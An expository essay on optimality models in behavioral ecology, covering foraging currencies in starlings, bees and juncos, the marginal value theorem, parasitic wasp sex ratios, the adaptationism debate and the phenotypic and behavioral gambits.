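Subtracting the energy spent from the energy gained would lower this ratio by exactly 1 for every stay, so the best stay would be the same. The factor of 10 doesn't change the best stay either. The rest of the formula on the right is the gross rate of a forager whose journeys take 160 seconds, and the best stay for journeys of that length is 40 seconds.

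A bird that stays 40 seconds may be maximizing efficiency, or it may be maximizing gross rate while treating a 40-second journey as if it took 160 seconds, perhaps because it has a poor sense of time or learned its habits somewhere with longer journeys. Both explanations predict exactly the same stay, but the first changes the currency and the second changes a constraint on what the bird knows.

Moving the patches closer together may not distinguish the two maximizers. If the journey takes 10 seconds, the efficiency maximizer stays 20 seconds, and so does a gross-rate maximizer that overestimates every journey fourfold, because it treats the journey as 40 seconds. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change how much energy the bird uses on the journey without changing how long it takes, for instance by letting the bird rest on a perch for part of the way. The table shows what happens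 when the bird's average energy use during travel falls by half, from 0.4 to 0.2 joules per second, while the journey still takes 40 seconds.

| What the forager maximizes | Travel time it acts on (s) | Best stay at full travel cost (s) | Best stay at half travel cost (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross rate | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Net rate | 40 | 23 | 21 |
| Energy gained per unit spent | 40 | 40 | 28 |
| Gross rate | 160 | 40 | 40 |

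The efficiency maximizer now leaves after about 28 seconds, while the bird that misjudges time still stays for 40. Even this test assumes that resting does not change the bird's estimate of the travel time. A bird that judged travel time by how tired it felt would also shorten its stay. Researchers who infer an AI system's goals from its behavior have a similar problem, and one way to approach it is to change what the system believes about its grader.

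The example also shows that an animal can lose little by maximizing the wrong currency. Staying 40 seconds instead of 23 lowers the net rate from about 0.82 to 0.75 joules per second. If the forager could use only 3,000 joules, it would gain a net 9,000 joules by staying 40 seconds, against about 8,400 by staying 23. Either mistake loses the animal less than a tenth of its gain, so an ecologist may need precise measurements to tell which currency it uses.

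The honeybee work ran into this problem. Kacelnik and colleagues tested their model under new conditions using data that Josué Núñez published in 1982 on bees that flew between 100 and 2,000 meters to an artificial source with varying nectar flow. Núñez found that the bees took larger loads when the source was farther away or when nectar flowed faster. Net rate and efficiency both predict these trends. They predict different load sizes, but those predictions depend heavily on how much energy a bee uses to carry nectar, which nobody had measured in Núñez's bees.

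Kacelnik and colleagues therefore worked backward from the observed loads, calculating for each currency how much energy bees would have to use to carry nectar for the predicted loads to match. Each currency could match the observations reasonably well at some value. Net rate needed a value above the highest they considered physiologically possible, whereas efficiency needed one below that limit, so they rejected net rate. They did not claim to have proved efficiency right, since some other currency might fit as well. Their model also made one clearly wrong prediction, that bees would fill their crops at every distance when nectar flowed fast. At 600 meters or less, the loads leveled off before the crop was full.

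This argument depends on the estimate of how much extra energy a bee uses to carry a heavier load, and later measurements cast doubt on that estimate. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees with the same weight of nectar in their crops used more energy when the source was richer. The increase may reflect how strongly the bee is motivated, with the weight adding little. If so, the efficiency explanation is doubtful even if bees do have a limited energy budget. If carrying more nectar doesn't use more energy, a bee at a source that never runs low should fill her crop whether she maximizes efficiency or net rate.

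Changes in an animal's surroundings can cause the same confusion. Starlings forage differently in company than alone. Vásquez and Kacelnik (2000), in *Foraging rate versus sociality in the starling Sturnus vulgaris*, point out that other birds might change what a starling is maximizing, or only how much food it can get. A bird that moves to a poorer patch next to its companions may value their company, or it may be avoiding competition at the richer patch.

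### Two ways to average a rate

Bateson and Kacelnik's experiment compared currencies that differ only in how an animal averages its experience. The long-term rate is total food divided by total time. The expected ratio is the average of the separate rates for each item, where each rate is the food divided by the time that item took. The two currencies are equal when every item takes the same time, but they can differ greatly when the times vary, because a very short wait produces a very high rate, which raises the expected ratio.

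Suppose a starling always gets five units of food, but waits either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds for it, with equal probability. Counting only the waiting time, its long-term rate is 10 units per 63 seconds, or about 0.16 units per second. The rates for the two waits are 2 and about 0.08 units per second, and their average, called the expected ratio, is about 1.04. A bird that maximizes long-term rate should value this option as much as a fixed wait of 31.5 seconds for the same food. A bird that uses the expected ratio should value it as much as a fixed wait of about 4.8 seconds.

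The long-term rate is more closely linked to fitness, because an animal that follows the expected ratio will sometimes choose an option that brings in less food over the day. Ecologists initially rejected the expected ratio for this reason. But in an earlier experiment by Bateson and Kacelnik, starlings strongly preferred the variable wait to a fixed 20-second wait, although the fixed option gave more food per second. Several other theories also predict a preference for the variable option, so the researchers wanted to measure how strong the preference was.

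The experiment used six wild-caught starlings that pecked at colored keys for turkey crumbs. One color gave the variable wait, and the other gave the certain wait. In each block of trials, the bird first sampled both options four times and then made two free choices. If it chose the variable option both times, a computer shortened the certain wait by one second, and if it chose the certain option both times, the computer lengthened that wait by one second. After many blocks, the certain wait should hover around the length at which the bird finds the two options equally good.

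Bateson and Kacelnik first checked the method by adjusting one option's wait against a certain wait of 20 seconds. The adjusted wait settled at an average of 21.8 seconds, close to the correct 20. Against the variable option, the adjusted wait fell from 20 seconds to an average of 5.61, near the 4.8 seconds that the expected ratio predicts and far from the 31.5 seconds that the long-term rate predicts. When the researchers then fixed the certain wait at each bird's average, the birds chose the variable option between 42 and 58 percent of the time, so they treated the two options as roughly equal.

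The result also depends on which periods the bird counts. Every trial ended with a 40-second pause during which the bird couldn't eat, so a forager that cares about lost opportunity should count it. Counting all the time in the trial raises the expected ratio's prediction from 4.8 to about 20.7 seconds. The birds apparently ignored the pause. Starlings do count travel time when they decide how long to stay in a patch, but travel comes between leaving one patch and eating in the next, whereas the pause came after the food and the birds never chose to enter it. Bateson and Kacelnik suggest that wild starlings may never have to wait like this after eating, so selection has not favored counting such waits, though they had not tested this.

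In a version of the experiment that adjusted the amount of food, four of the six birds kept choosing the variable option however much food the certain one offered, and the researchers abandoned that test. If the birds were using the expected ratio, the certain option would have needed about 21 units of food to be equally attractive, which may be more than a starling can eat at once. In a follow-up with smaller amounts, the expected ratio predicted 5 units and the long-term rate predicted 3.2 at most. The birds settled at an average of 4.25, which was significantly above the long-term rate's predictions but not significantly below 5. With only six birds, however, the test could easily have missed a real difference from 5.

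Bateson and Kacelnik considered whether the birds might be maximizing long-term rate with limited mental abilities. The birds pecked fastest when food was due, so they remembered the waits and not just the rate for each item. If they had remembered only their last experience of each option, the certain wait should have settled near 60 seconds. Fear of an interrupted meal could also make long waits unattractive, but these birds had been through thousands of trials that always ended in food.

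The remaining possibility is that the choice of average seldom matters in the wild. If very short waits are rare there, starlings would make nearly the same choices under either currency, and selection between the two would be weak. The experiment made the difference large by pairing a very short wait with a very long one. Bateson and Kacelnik found a currency that described their starlings' choices well, but they could see no obvious advantage for the birds in using it. Like an economist's utility, the currency therefore describes the choices more than it explains them.

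### When the average is not enough

Both ways of averaging a rate treat a steady supply of three seeds as equal to a supply that gives zero or six with equal probability, if the birds wait equally long for each. Stephens points out that any model in which an animal maximizes an average rate implies that it should have no preference between such options, however variable one of them is. But for a small bird in winter, the choice between them can determine whether it survives.

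Suppose a bird will make ten more choices before dark. Both options average 30 seeds over ten choices, but the steady option always gives exactly 30. If the bird needs 24 seeds to survive the night, the steady option is safe, while choosing the variable option every time leaves it short about 17 percent of the time. If it needs 36 seeds, the steady option guarantees starvation, while the variable option gives it enough food about 38 percent of the time, when six or more of the ten choices succeed. A bird that minimizes its chance of starving should therefore choose the steady option when it expects to have enough food and the variable option when it does not. Ecologists call this the energy budget rule.

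Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested the idea in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds. The birds preferred a fixed amount of food when they were getting enough to maintain their weight and a variable amount when they were not. *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco 1981) describes a larger set of experiments with four dark-eyed juncos. At 10 degrees Celsius with ten hours of light a day, a junco needed about 765 millet seeds to get through 24 hours, and it still needed about 602 after the first 90 minutes of feeding.

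Caraco then controlled whether a bird could expect to reach that total. In one treatment, he withheld food for an hour and then supplied 120 seeds an hour, which would provide 900 by the end of the day. In another, he withheld food for four hours and then supplied 60 an hour, which would provide 270. In each experiment, the bird first learned about two feeding stations in 24 trials and then chose between them 25 times. One station always gave the same number of seeds, while the other gave one of two numbers with equal probability and the same average.

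When the juncos could expect more than enough food, they significantly preferred the constant station in 26 of 34 experiments and the variable one in 2. When they could expect too little, they preferred the variable station in 19 of 20 experiments and never preferred the constant one. When supply roughly matched need, the most common result was no clear preference.

A fixed liking for variable or constant food can't explain a preference that reverses with the energy budget. Maximizing the average rate of intake can't explain it either, because the two stations always had equal averages. The experiments don't show how much average intake a hungry junco would give up for a chance of reaching its target, since the variable station never gave it less on average. They also don't show how the bird decides. The treatment with too little food combined a longer fast with a slower supply, so a bird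 that simply gambled when hungry would make the same choices as one that accurately forecast the day's food.

Minimizing the risk of starvation has a much clearer connection to fitness than the starlings' expected ratio does, and theorists had proposed it before Caraco ran these tests. But it has not held up as a general rule. Houston and Rosenström cite a count by Kacelnik and El Mouden, who found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies that varied the energy budget and offered variable amounts of food. Some of those failures may reflect the experimenters' assumptions about what the animals could expect. For example, a bird that can also breed if it gathers enough food has two targets, and may do best with an intermediate level of variability.

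The order of an animal's choices provides a more detailed test. Under the energy budget rule, an animal that can choose afresh each time should never abandon the variable option after a bad result, because that result leaves it further from its target and more dependent on luck to reach it. Yet monkeys and humans often switch after a loss and repeat a choice after a win. This looks more like learning which option gives better results than like calculating the chance of surviving the night.

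Animals almost always prefer variable waits to fixed ones with the same average, whether or not they can expect enough food. The energy budget rule predicts that this expectation should affect their preference for variable waits as well as variable amounts. The expected ratio explains the preference for variable waits, because it gives short waits so much weight. But it predicts no preference between Caraco's feeding stations, where only the number of seeds varied. Neither rule accounts for both the juncos, which fit the energy budget rule, and the starlings, which fit the expected ratio.

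## How well have the predictions done, and what may be changed when one fails?

Foraging models have usually been right about the direction in which an animal's behavior changes, but they have seldom predicted by how much. In a 1986 book, Stephens and John Krebs tabulated 125 studies of foraging and found only 11 that unambiguously matched a quantitative prediction. Stephens later added that he and Krebs had accepted each study's own interpretation of its results, and that critics had disputed some of the 11. But about 64 percent of the studies had not set out to test quantitative predictions. If all 11 matches came from the other 45 or so, about a quarter of those studies succeeded.

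### Why the trends did better than the numbers

The most successful prediction is that animals stay longer in each patch when travel between patches takes longer. By 1990, Stephens knew of only two exceptions. In one, travel time had no effect on how long the animals stayed, and in the other, it had an effect where the model predicted none. He thought the link between travel time and length of stay might be the most general trend that two decades of modeling in behavioral ecology had uncovered. Animals also tend to attack the most profitable prey. Even Gray, a severe critic of the models, found support for this in more than 75 percent of the relevant studies.

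Other predictions did worse. Researchers consistently rejected the prediction that an animal takes either every item of a type or none, as they did with the great tits. Results have been mixed for the prediction that an animal's decision to take a type of prey does not depend on how common that type is. Stephens thinks the better studies tend to support it, but he concedes that a simple count of studies does not.

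Schoener and Gray reviewed this record in the same 1987 collection and reached opposite conclusions. Schoener concluded that tests had often verified the theory and that researchers should pursue it further. Gray concluded that foraging models, like all other optimality models, had failed so badly that they "weigh like a nightmare on the brain of the living." They disagreed partly about how much an easy success should count. Gray thought it trivially obvious that animals would prefer profitable prey, but Schoener replied that it had not been obvious to ecologists before the models existed.

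Stephens, who sides more with Schoener, points out that the successful predictions are the ones that depend least on a model's details. McNamara argued in 1982 that any model in which animals maximize their rate of intake will predict longer stays after longer journeys. The all-or-nothing rule, by contrast, depends heavily on the details. This difference explains why some predictions succeeded and others failed, but it also means that the successes are weak evidence about which model is right. In the patch example from the previous section, a forager that maximizes energy gained per joule spent also stays longer when travel takes longer. Stephens therefore stopped arguing that animals maximize their long-term rate of intake and claimed only that they tend to choose options that give more food in less time.

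Field studies can test predicted trends too. Thums (2013) used the rate at which southern elephant seals drifted in the water to estimate how fat they were, and so how well they had been feeding. The seals' dives were longer where patches were relatively poor, which is consistent with the marginal value theorem. But the theorem does not predict this trend for every gain curve, so a strict test would also need the seals' own curve.

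Many tests also used animals or surroundings that did not satisfy the models' assumptions. Dunning (1990), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, reviewed studies of how birds choose and leave patches and found that at least some of them violated virtually every assumption he examined. Such a study provides weak evidence about the model whether the prediction fails or succeeds.

### Animals that stay too long

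If the quantitative failures were due only to imprecise measurement, animals should leave patches too early about as often as too late. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) surveyed 26 studies in which animals' stays could be compared with the theorem's predictions. Behavior differed from the prediction in 23 of them. Staying too long was the more common error in 19 of those studies, and leaving too early was more common in two, one of which was Parker's work on dung flies. The other two found both errors about equally often.

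The animals that overstayed included pigeons, great tits, fruit flies and bluegill, a freshwater fish. On average, the bluegill stayed between 4 and 157 percent longer than predicted. Kacelnik's starlings also overstayed more often than they left early, even though their average loads changed with travel time much as the theorem predicted.

Chance is a poor explanation for the long stays, even though the studies were not fully independent. If each of the 21 studies with a clear direction had been equally likely to find stays longer or shorter than predicted, 19 or more would have found longer stays only about once in 9,000 times. That calculation assumes independence, but some of the studies came from the same laboratories and used the same species. Nonacs also did not check the studies' assumptions or calculations, so a mistake that many researchers shared could have produced part of the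 pattern.

Nonacs proposed that the theorem leaves out danger and the animal's own condition, both of which matter to animals. He used stochastic dynamic programming, which works backward from later outcomes to find the best action for an animal at each level of energy reserves. In his model, a predator lies in ambush in some of the patches. The forager's risk of meeting it is 10 percent in its first time period in a patch but less than 2 percent by the tenth, because a forager that has survived that long is probably alone. Each move to another patch carries a further 5 percent risk of death. An animal that stays in a depleted patch therefore gives up some food but avoids the dangers of moving. In the model, it was consistently best to stay longer than the theorem predicts.

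Some of the surveyed results fit this explanation. For example, blue jays fed beforehand overstayed more than hungry ones, and in the model, animals with large reserves generally use up patches more thoroughly. But the blue jay study was already in the survey that the model was meant to explain. Most of the studies also did not report predation risk or the animals' reserves, so Nonacs could not check whether overstaying was greatest where his model predicted.

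Animals might also overstay because they cannot time their departures well. Adler and Kotar (1999) modeled a "blundering" forager, whose chance of leaving at any moment does not depend on how long it has stayed. When the environment is good enough by their measure, the best such forager stays longer on average than one that can leave at exactly the right time. The patch example gives another reason for foragers with poor timing to err on the late side. With 40 seconds of travel, the best stay was 20 seconds, for an average of 1.11 joules per second. Leaving 10 seconds early lowers the average to 1.0, and so does leaving 20 seconds late.

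New experiments could help distinguish between danger and poor timing as explanations. Nonacs suggests that desert rodents may stay longer in each patch when avoiding rattlesnakes, which wait in ambush, but spend more time in a refuge when avoiding owls, which search for prey. Poor timing alone gives no reason to expect this difference.

### Sex ratios in parasitic wasps

The proportion of sons a mother produces is reputed to match theory more closely than foraging does. The best-known cases are parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects. A wasp mother can choose the sex of her offspring because fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons. In some species, the young mate where they emerge, before the daughters fly away. If only one mother has laid eggs there, her sons compete only with each other, and extra sons bring her no more grandchildren. W.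 D. Hamilton published a model of this situation, called local mate competition, in 1967.

Suppose that n females lay the same number of eggs in one place. One of them makes a fraction s of her eggs sons, and all the others make a fraction r. If we count her success as her daughters plus her sons' matings, per egg, it is

W = (1 − s) + s × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [s + (n − 1)r]

The last fraction is the number of daughters per son in the whole group, and so the average number of mates for each son. To find the evolutionarily stable strategy, we take the derivative of W with respect to s, set it to zero and then set s equal to r, which gives

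r = (n − 1) / 2n

Two females should each produce a quarter sons and four should each produce three-eighths. With many females, the proportion approaches one half. A lone female should produce no sons at all, which cannot be literally right because somebody has to mate with her daughters. The sensible reading is that she should produce very few. (Inbreeding and the wasps' unusual genetics lower the other values slightly.)

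The model predicts a definite number for each group size, but biologists have still disagreed about how well the wasps fit it. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) describes opposite readings of the same data, the sex ratios that Werren published in 1980. One book reported that the predictions "are met with incredible precision." Another pointed readers to the close fit, next to a plot that omitted some of the points farthest from the prediction. A third author saw "a great deal of scatter." None of them had said in advance how large a mismatch would count against the model.

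Even with formal tests, the verdict can depend on which test is used. A standard goodness-of-fit test squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. If the model predicts no sons from a lone female and she has one, the test divides by zero and the misfit is infinite. A researcher could instead measure the correlation between predicted and observed values. That test is easier to pass, because wasps that always produced twice the predicted proportion of sons would still show a perfect correlation.

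Orzack and his colleagues made a more careful test with *Nasonia vitripennis*. They bred 12 strains, each descended from a single female from the same population, and measured how many sons the females produced when alone, on hosts that already carried another wasp's eggs, and alongside different numbers of other females. In most strains, the sex ratio changed in the predicted direction. But across groups of different sizes, no strain's rank correlation with the predictions was close enough to perfect to pass even the less strict kind of test, and the strains differed significantly in how well they fit the predictions. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection pushes sex ratios in the direction the models predict without making each female's behavior optimal.

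### Are failed models just rewritten stories?

When a prediction fails, a researcher can nearly always find an assumption to change. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this kind of reasoning in their 1979 critique of what they called the adaptationist program. According to Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism*, their main complaint was that biologists divided an animal into traits and looked for the purpose of each as if it could evolve separately, when many traits change together.

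Novick discusses Tim Lewens's imaginary animal, which shows how this can mislead. It runs on its hind legs and doesn't use its forelimbs, but its development ties the lengths of all four limbs together. Selection for long hind legs gives it long forelimbs too, although short ones would be better. A biologist who asked what the long forelimbs were good for could probably think of an answer, but it would be wrong.

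Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that all of Gould and Lewontin's alternative explanations ultimately involved natural selection, so they were legitimate parts of the adaptationist program, and that the fault lay with people who carried it out badly. Novick thinks this misses the point, because selection can be part of an explanation without being the most interesting part. The reply also lets researchers answer each failed prediction with another story about selection. The UC Santa Cruz course page *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses* calls Gould and Lewontin's picture of adaptationist research a caricature, but credits their attack with prompting a burst of work on optimal foraging.

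Orzack and Sober answer the just-so charge differently. They point out that it is just as easy to invent stories in which selection played little part, since a biologist can always attribute an odd trait to chance or to some unknown genetic link. If the ease of inventing stories made explanations based on selection untestable, it would make the alternatives untestable too. They conclude that the only way forward is to test particular models properly.

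*Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time* (Pierce and Ollason, 1987) was the harshest attack on foraging research. Its most basic objection is that nobody can divide an animal's life into separate activities and expect selection to maximize success at each. A bird that feeds slowly because it is watching for hawks is not maximizing its food intake. A researcher can redescribe the activity as "foraging while avoiding predators", but only after seeing that the simpler model failed. Pierce and Ollason also argue that evolution does not solve fixed problems, because the animals and the problem change together. They add that animals may fall short of the optimum because the right genetic variation never arose or because they cannot learn fast enough.

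Pierce and Ollason also claim that researchers cannot test what a behavior is for. A model has to include the features of the environment that matter to the animal, and researchers can only find these out by watching what it does. They could therefore make any behavior fit any purpose by choosing the right assumptions about what the animal perceives. This is a real danger, but Pierce and Ollason overlook that researchers can watch one behavior to learn about another. For example, researchers could train a bird to peck one of two keys to find out whether it can tell two kinds of prey apart. They could then use the answer in a model of its diet, without relying on the diet data to choose the assumption.

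Their complaints about how researchers had tested the models are harder to dismiss. One is that researchers often looked for agreement with a prediction, which is easier to find with poor data than with good data. Suppose a model predicts that birds will stay 20 seconds per visit, but they actually stay 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A researcher who times only five visits has a margin of error of about 12 seconds and will usually report that the model fits. With 100 visits, the margin falls to about 2 seconds, and the researcher will usually report a mismatch.

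Pierce and Ollason also criticize an experiment that Cowie published in 1977, in which great tits stayed in patches longer than he had predicted. He had ignored the fact that traveling and searching use different amounts of energy. Once he included this difference, the predictions no longer differed significantly from the data, and he concluded that the birds foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason say he should have measured the difference in an experiment first. The correction was plausible, since flying uses a lot of energy and birds should stay longer in a patch when travel takes more energy. But almost any change that lengthened the predicted stay would have improved the fit.

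The revised dung fly model also fit better than the original, but researchers had anatomical evidence for its new assumption. The better fit was the only support for Cowie's revision.

In a reply published alongside Pierce and Ollason's article, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel called the article an attack on a straw man and said that modelers had a much more sophisticated view of the limits on evolution than their critics allowed. They also argued that every science has some circular statements among its deepest assumptions, so a circular definition of fitness would not make evolutionary theory empty. Yet they agreed with some of the points near the end of the article's list, where the complaints about testing appear.

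### Testing a model without testing optimality itself

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a particular model is right with whether animals are optimal at all. John Maynard Smith wrote in 1978 that researchers have to assume optimality and can test only what a behavior achieves. Pierce and Ollason reply that, in that case, no result can be evidence that animals forage optimally. They are right, but a result can still be evidence that an animal maximizes one thing and not another.

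Nonacs and Dill (1993) defend this view in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* The ecologist Ward had proposed satisficing, which means doing well enough to meet some minimum, as a rival to optimality. Nonacs and Dill argue that optimization is a way of building models, not a single model. Researchers cannot test whether an animal makes the best possible trade-off among everything it does, and should not try, because a perfectly adapted animal is by definition one that leaves the most offspring. They can test and reject the simpler models they build this way. A claim that animals satisfice becomes testable only when someone specifies the minimum they must meet.

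Their own experiments with the ant *Lasius pallitarsis* show how this works. They first fed each colony one of five liquid diets, the weakest 16 times more dilute than the strongest, and measured how much each diet contributed to brood growth. Colonies on the full-strength diet did not grow significantly faster than those on the half-strength one. Extra energy could therefore be worth little to a colony, especially if workers died collecting it.

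Nonacs and Dill then gave colonies a choice between a safe patch with poor food and a dangerous patch with better food. Colonies that maximized energy intake would always use the dangerous patch, while those that minimized worker deaths would always use the safe one. Colonies that maximized growth would use the dangerous patch more when its better food would produce more brood. Differences in energy explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the colonies' choices, but differences in expected growth explained about 82 percent. The colonies used both patches equally when the extra growth roughly made up for the workers they lost.

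This also answers part of the objection that feeding and avoiding predators are not separate activities. Nonacs and Dill measured both in the same currency, colony growth, without assuming that they were separate, and compared that currency's predictions with those of two rivals. The result doesn't show that the ants are optimal in any wider sense, since another currency might predict their behavior better.

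### Orzack and Sober's test of optimality

Orzack and Sober think researchers can and should test optimality itself, one trait at a time. They distinguish three claims about a trait. The weakest is that natural selection played some role in its evolution, which is probably true of most traits. A stronger one is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection is enough to explain the trait and the trait is locally optimal, meaning it beats the available alternatives. Selection can be important without producing an optimum. For example, animals that carry two different versions of a gene may do best, but they cannot pass that combination to all their offspring, so the best trait never becomes universal.

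A correct prediction about a trend supports only the claim that selection was important. For a model to support optimality, Orzack and Sober require that its numerical predictions fit the data by a reasonable statistical criterion and that individuals not differ significantly in how well they fit. Without the second requirement, a model predicting that birds stay 20 seconds could pass because half of them stayed 10 seconds and half stayed 30, even though no bird behaved as predicted.

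Nonacs and Dill are more tolerant of individual differences. Ward had cited a study of ground squirrels in which 63 percent chose the best diet and the rest had lower reproductive success, and he took this as a failure of the optimality model. Nonacs and Dill reply that variation will probably persist where the environment changes, and that the proportion of optimal foragers should rise if conditions stay the same. Under Orzack and Sober's test, the squirrels would not count as optimal while they differed so much, though selection might still be important.

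Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies with the data needed to tell whether a trait was optimal or selection had only played an important role in it. One was the work on *Nasonia*, which did not support optimality. The other, by Jane Brockmann and colleagues, was on digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the proportions of wasps digging and entering closely matched the model, and individuals did not differ significantly in how often they dug. The same model failed in Michigan. Even the New Hampshire result is open to doubt, because a female makes only about a dozen such choices in her life. If one wasp tended to dig half the time and another three-quarters of the time, their records would often look alike.

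Orzack and Sober suggest that 40 or 50 such studies could settle whether adaptationism is true. They would accept it if 45 out of 50 traits proved locally optimal. But they admit it is unclear how to count traits. For example, they treated the three sex ratio behaviors of *Nasonia* as one because at least two of them are correlated. Biologists also tend to study traits that already look useful, so 50 published cases might not represent traits in general.

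Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, objects that an accurate prediction does not by itself show that a model explains a trait. A model can predict correctly from false assumptions, so researchers need separate reasons to believe that it describes what shaped the animal. Orzack and Sober accept a version of this objection, noting that models with and without selection can predict exactly the same distribution of a trait, in which case even a perfect fit would not favor selection. Rice adds that few evolutionary biologists, if any, use optimality models to test adaptationism.

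Novick develops another objection from work by Mingjun Zhang. Imagine a population split into small groups, in which a much better trait can evolve only through an intermediate form that is worse than the present one. Selection alone would eliminate the intermediate form, but in one group it becomes common by chance, and the better trait then evolves from it. Migrants carry this trait to the other groups, and selection makes it universal. An optimality model predicts the final result perfectly, just as it would for a single large population that already had the better trait, even though the trait would not have evolved here without chance.

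According to Novick, the test can at best explain why a trait beat the available alternatives, not why those alternatives were available. The first explanation may be enough for an ecologist who wants to know why a starling leaves a lawn after a certain time, but finding out how much of evolution is due to selection requires both.

### Six standards for an optimality model

These disputes suggest six standards for judging a prediction that selection has produced a particular behavior. A study that does not meet one of them can still be informative, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

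1. The options are stated. An elephant that could fly would escape more predators, as Orzack and Sober note, but its inability to fly tells us nothing about whether its actual behavior is the best available. A researcher who can add or remove options after seeing the result can make almost any behavior look optimal.

2. The currency is fixed beforehand on independent grounds. The researcher needs a reason to connect it to fitness that does not come from the behavior the model is meant to predict. The feeding trials gave Nonacs and Dill such a reason for using colony growth.

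3. Constraints are measured separately. If a model depends on how fast food runs out, what flying costs or what an animal can perceive, the evidence should come from other observations. Otherwise a wrong currency and a wrong constraint can compensate for each other.

4. A named rival predicts something different. A correct prediction that every rival also makes cannot favor one of them. The rival need not be another optimality model. It might be a simple habit, or an account in which selection plays no part.

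5. Fit is reported with its error. The researcher says how far the prediction was from the behavior, how uncertain the measurement was and how much individuals differed. The size of mismatch that would count against the model should be settled before anyone sees the data.

6. A model revised after failure is tested on new data. Any assumption may be changed, but the data that prompted the change cannot also confirm it. Cowie could have met this standard by measuring the energy costs of travel and search, changing the cost of travel and predicting how long the birds would stay under the new conditions.

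## Does selection for a behavior show what produces it?

A model could meet all six standards and still not show how the animal makes its choices. Selection acts on what an animal does, because that affects its survival and reproduction. But the animal inherits genes, which help build the nervous system that produces the behavior. Ecologists usually leave the genes and the nervous system out of their models.

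### The phenotypic gambit and the behavioral gambit

Alan Grafen named the first of these omissions the phenotypic gambit in 1984. A phenotype is an observable trait, such as how long a fly copulates. A biologist who takes the gambit studies a trait as if the simplest possible genetic system controlled it. In that system, each strategy has its own version of a single gene, called an allele, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy unchanged. Mutation also produces every strategy often enough for selection to act on it. Eriksson, Strimling and Cownden (2017) similarly describe the approach as assuming that a single allele controls the behavior. Biologists know that this is false for most behavior, but they hope that selection will produce the same result under the actual genetic system.

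The gambit lets research start before anyone understands the genetics. Parker could predict how long dung flies copulate without identifying any gene that affects it. The gambit also lets one theory cover very different species. West, Dall and colleagues, in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century*, note that viruses cooperate by blocking immune signals, bacteria by making iron-scavenging molecules, and birds by feeding their siblings. They argue that biologists have generally found principles that hold across such different cases only by ignoring genetics and mechanisms.

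Some biologists doubt on theoretical grounds that selection optimizes fitness in any useful sense. *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* describes Grafen's later attempt to answer them by linking population genetics mathematically to optimization. *The phenotypic gambit* (Rubin 2016) shows how genetics can change the outcome. In one of its examples, two animals each demand a third, a half or two-thirds of some food, and both get nothing if their demands total more than all of it. If offspring simply copy one parent, a population in which every animal demands half is stable. But if each animal carries two alleles and demands half only when they differ, the population can't remain all half-demanders, because on average half the offspring of two such parents have matching alleles and demand either a third or two-thirds. The population settles with about 40 percent demanding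 a third, 47 percent demanding half and the rest demanding two-thirds.

*Exposing the behavioral gambit* (Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau, 2013) identifies the other omission. Even if genes impose no limits, a starling has to arrive at the right leaving time for each lawn through learning and other psychological mechanisms. Standard models assume that these mechanisms never prevent it from behaving optimally. The researchers argue that this assumption is sometimes wrong, and that ecologists would do better to ask how selection shapes the mechanisms. *The Evolution of Mechanisms Underlying Behaviour* (Fawcett, Marshall and Higginson, 2015) points out that selection can change behavior only by changing the mechanisms that underlie it.

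The sex ratios of parasitic wasps show this kind of limit. A mother can produce the best proportion of sons only if she can tell how many other females are laying in the same place. West and colleagues report that a *Nasonia* female detects other females by the eggs they have laid, not by their presence. A female that arrives first finds no eggs, even if three others are about to follow her, so she may produce too few sons. Fig wasps also make larger errors when a fig contains a number of females that their species seldom encounters in nature.

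### Two rules for leaving a patch

A rule of thumb is a simple procedure that gives good results without calculating the best option. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, write that behavioral ecologists generally believe animals use such rules, but leave them out of their models because the rules come close enough to the optimum. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer think leaving them out usually works, partly because ecologists are often satisfied with predicting the rough form of a behavior.

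A bumblebee feeding on a spike of flowers has to decide when to fly to another plant. She remembers only the last few flowers she visited, so she returns more and more often to flowers she has already emptied. In 2000, Goulson proposed that leaving after finding two empty flowers is a good solution, and this matched how bumblebees behaved.

A simplified example shows why the rule works. Suppose that each plant has ten full flowers, that the bee picks flowers at random with no memory of where she has been, and that flying to the next plant takes as long as three flower visits. If she could keep count of the flowers she had emptied, she would do best to leave after the fifth. Emptying five takes her 10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + 10/7 + 10/6 visits on average, or about 6.5, so her rate would be

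5 / (3 + 6.5) ≈ 0.53 full flowers per visit time

At that point, her chance of finding nectar on the next visit is 0.5, just below her average rate. This is the leaving condition of the marginal value theorem. A bee that leaves at her second empty flower averages about five full flowers in seven visits, for a rate of 0.50. She loses less than 6 percent, and she doesn't need to know how many flowers the plant has or how far away the next one is.

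The rule does much worse if the plants are far apart. If flying to the next one takes as long as 30 visits, the bee that keeps count should empty nine of the ten flowers, for a rate of 0.18. The bee that always leaves at her second empty flower behaves as before and gets 0.13, about a quarter less. Moving the plants apart would therefore distinguish this fixed rule from the optimum, though a real bee might learn to put up with more empty flowers when travel takes longer.

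The parasitoid wasp *Venturia canescens*, which lays its eggs in caterpillars, uses a different rule. When a female arrives at a patch, the concentration of host scent determines how strongly she tends to stay. This tendency weakens as she gets used to the scent and drops further each time she finds a host.

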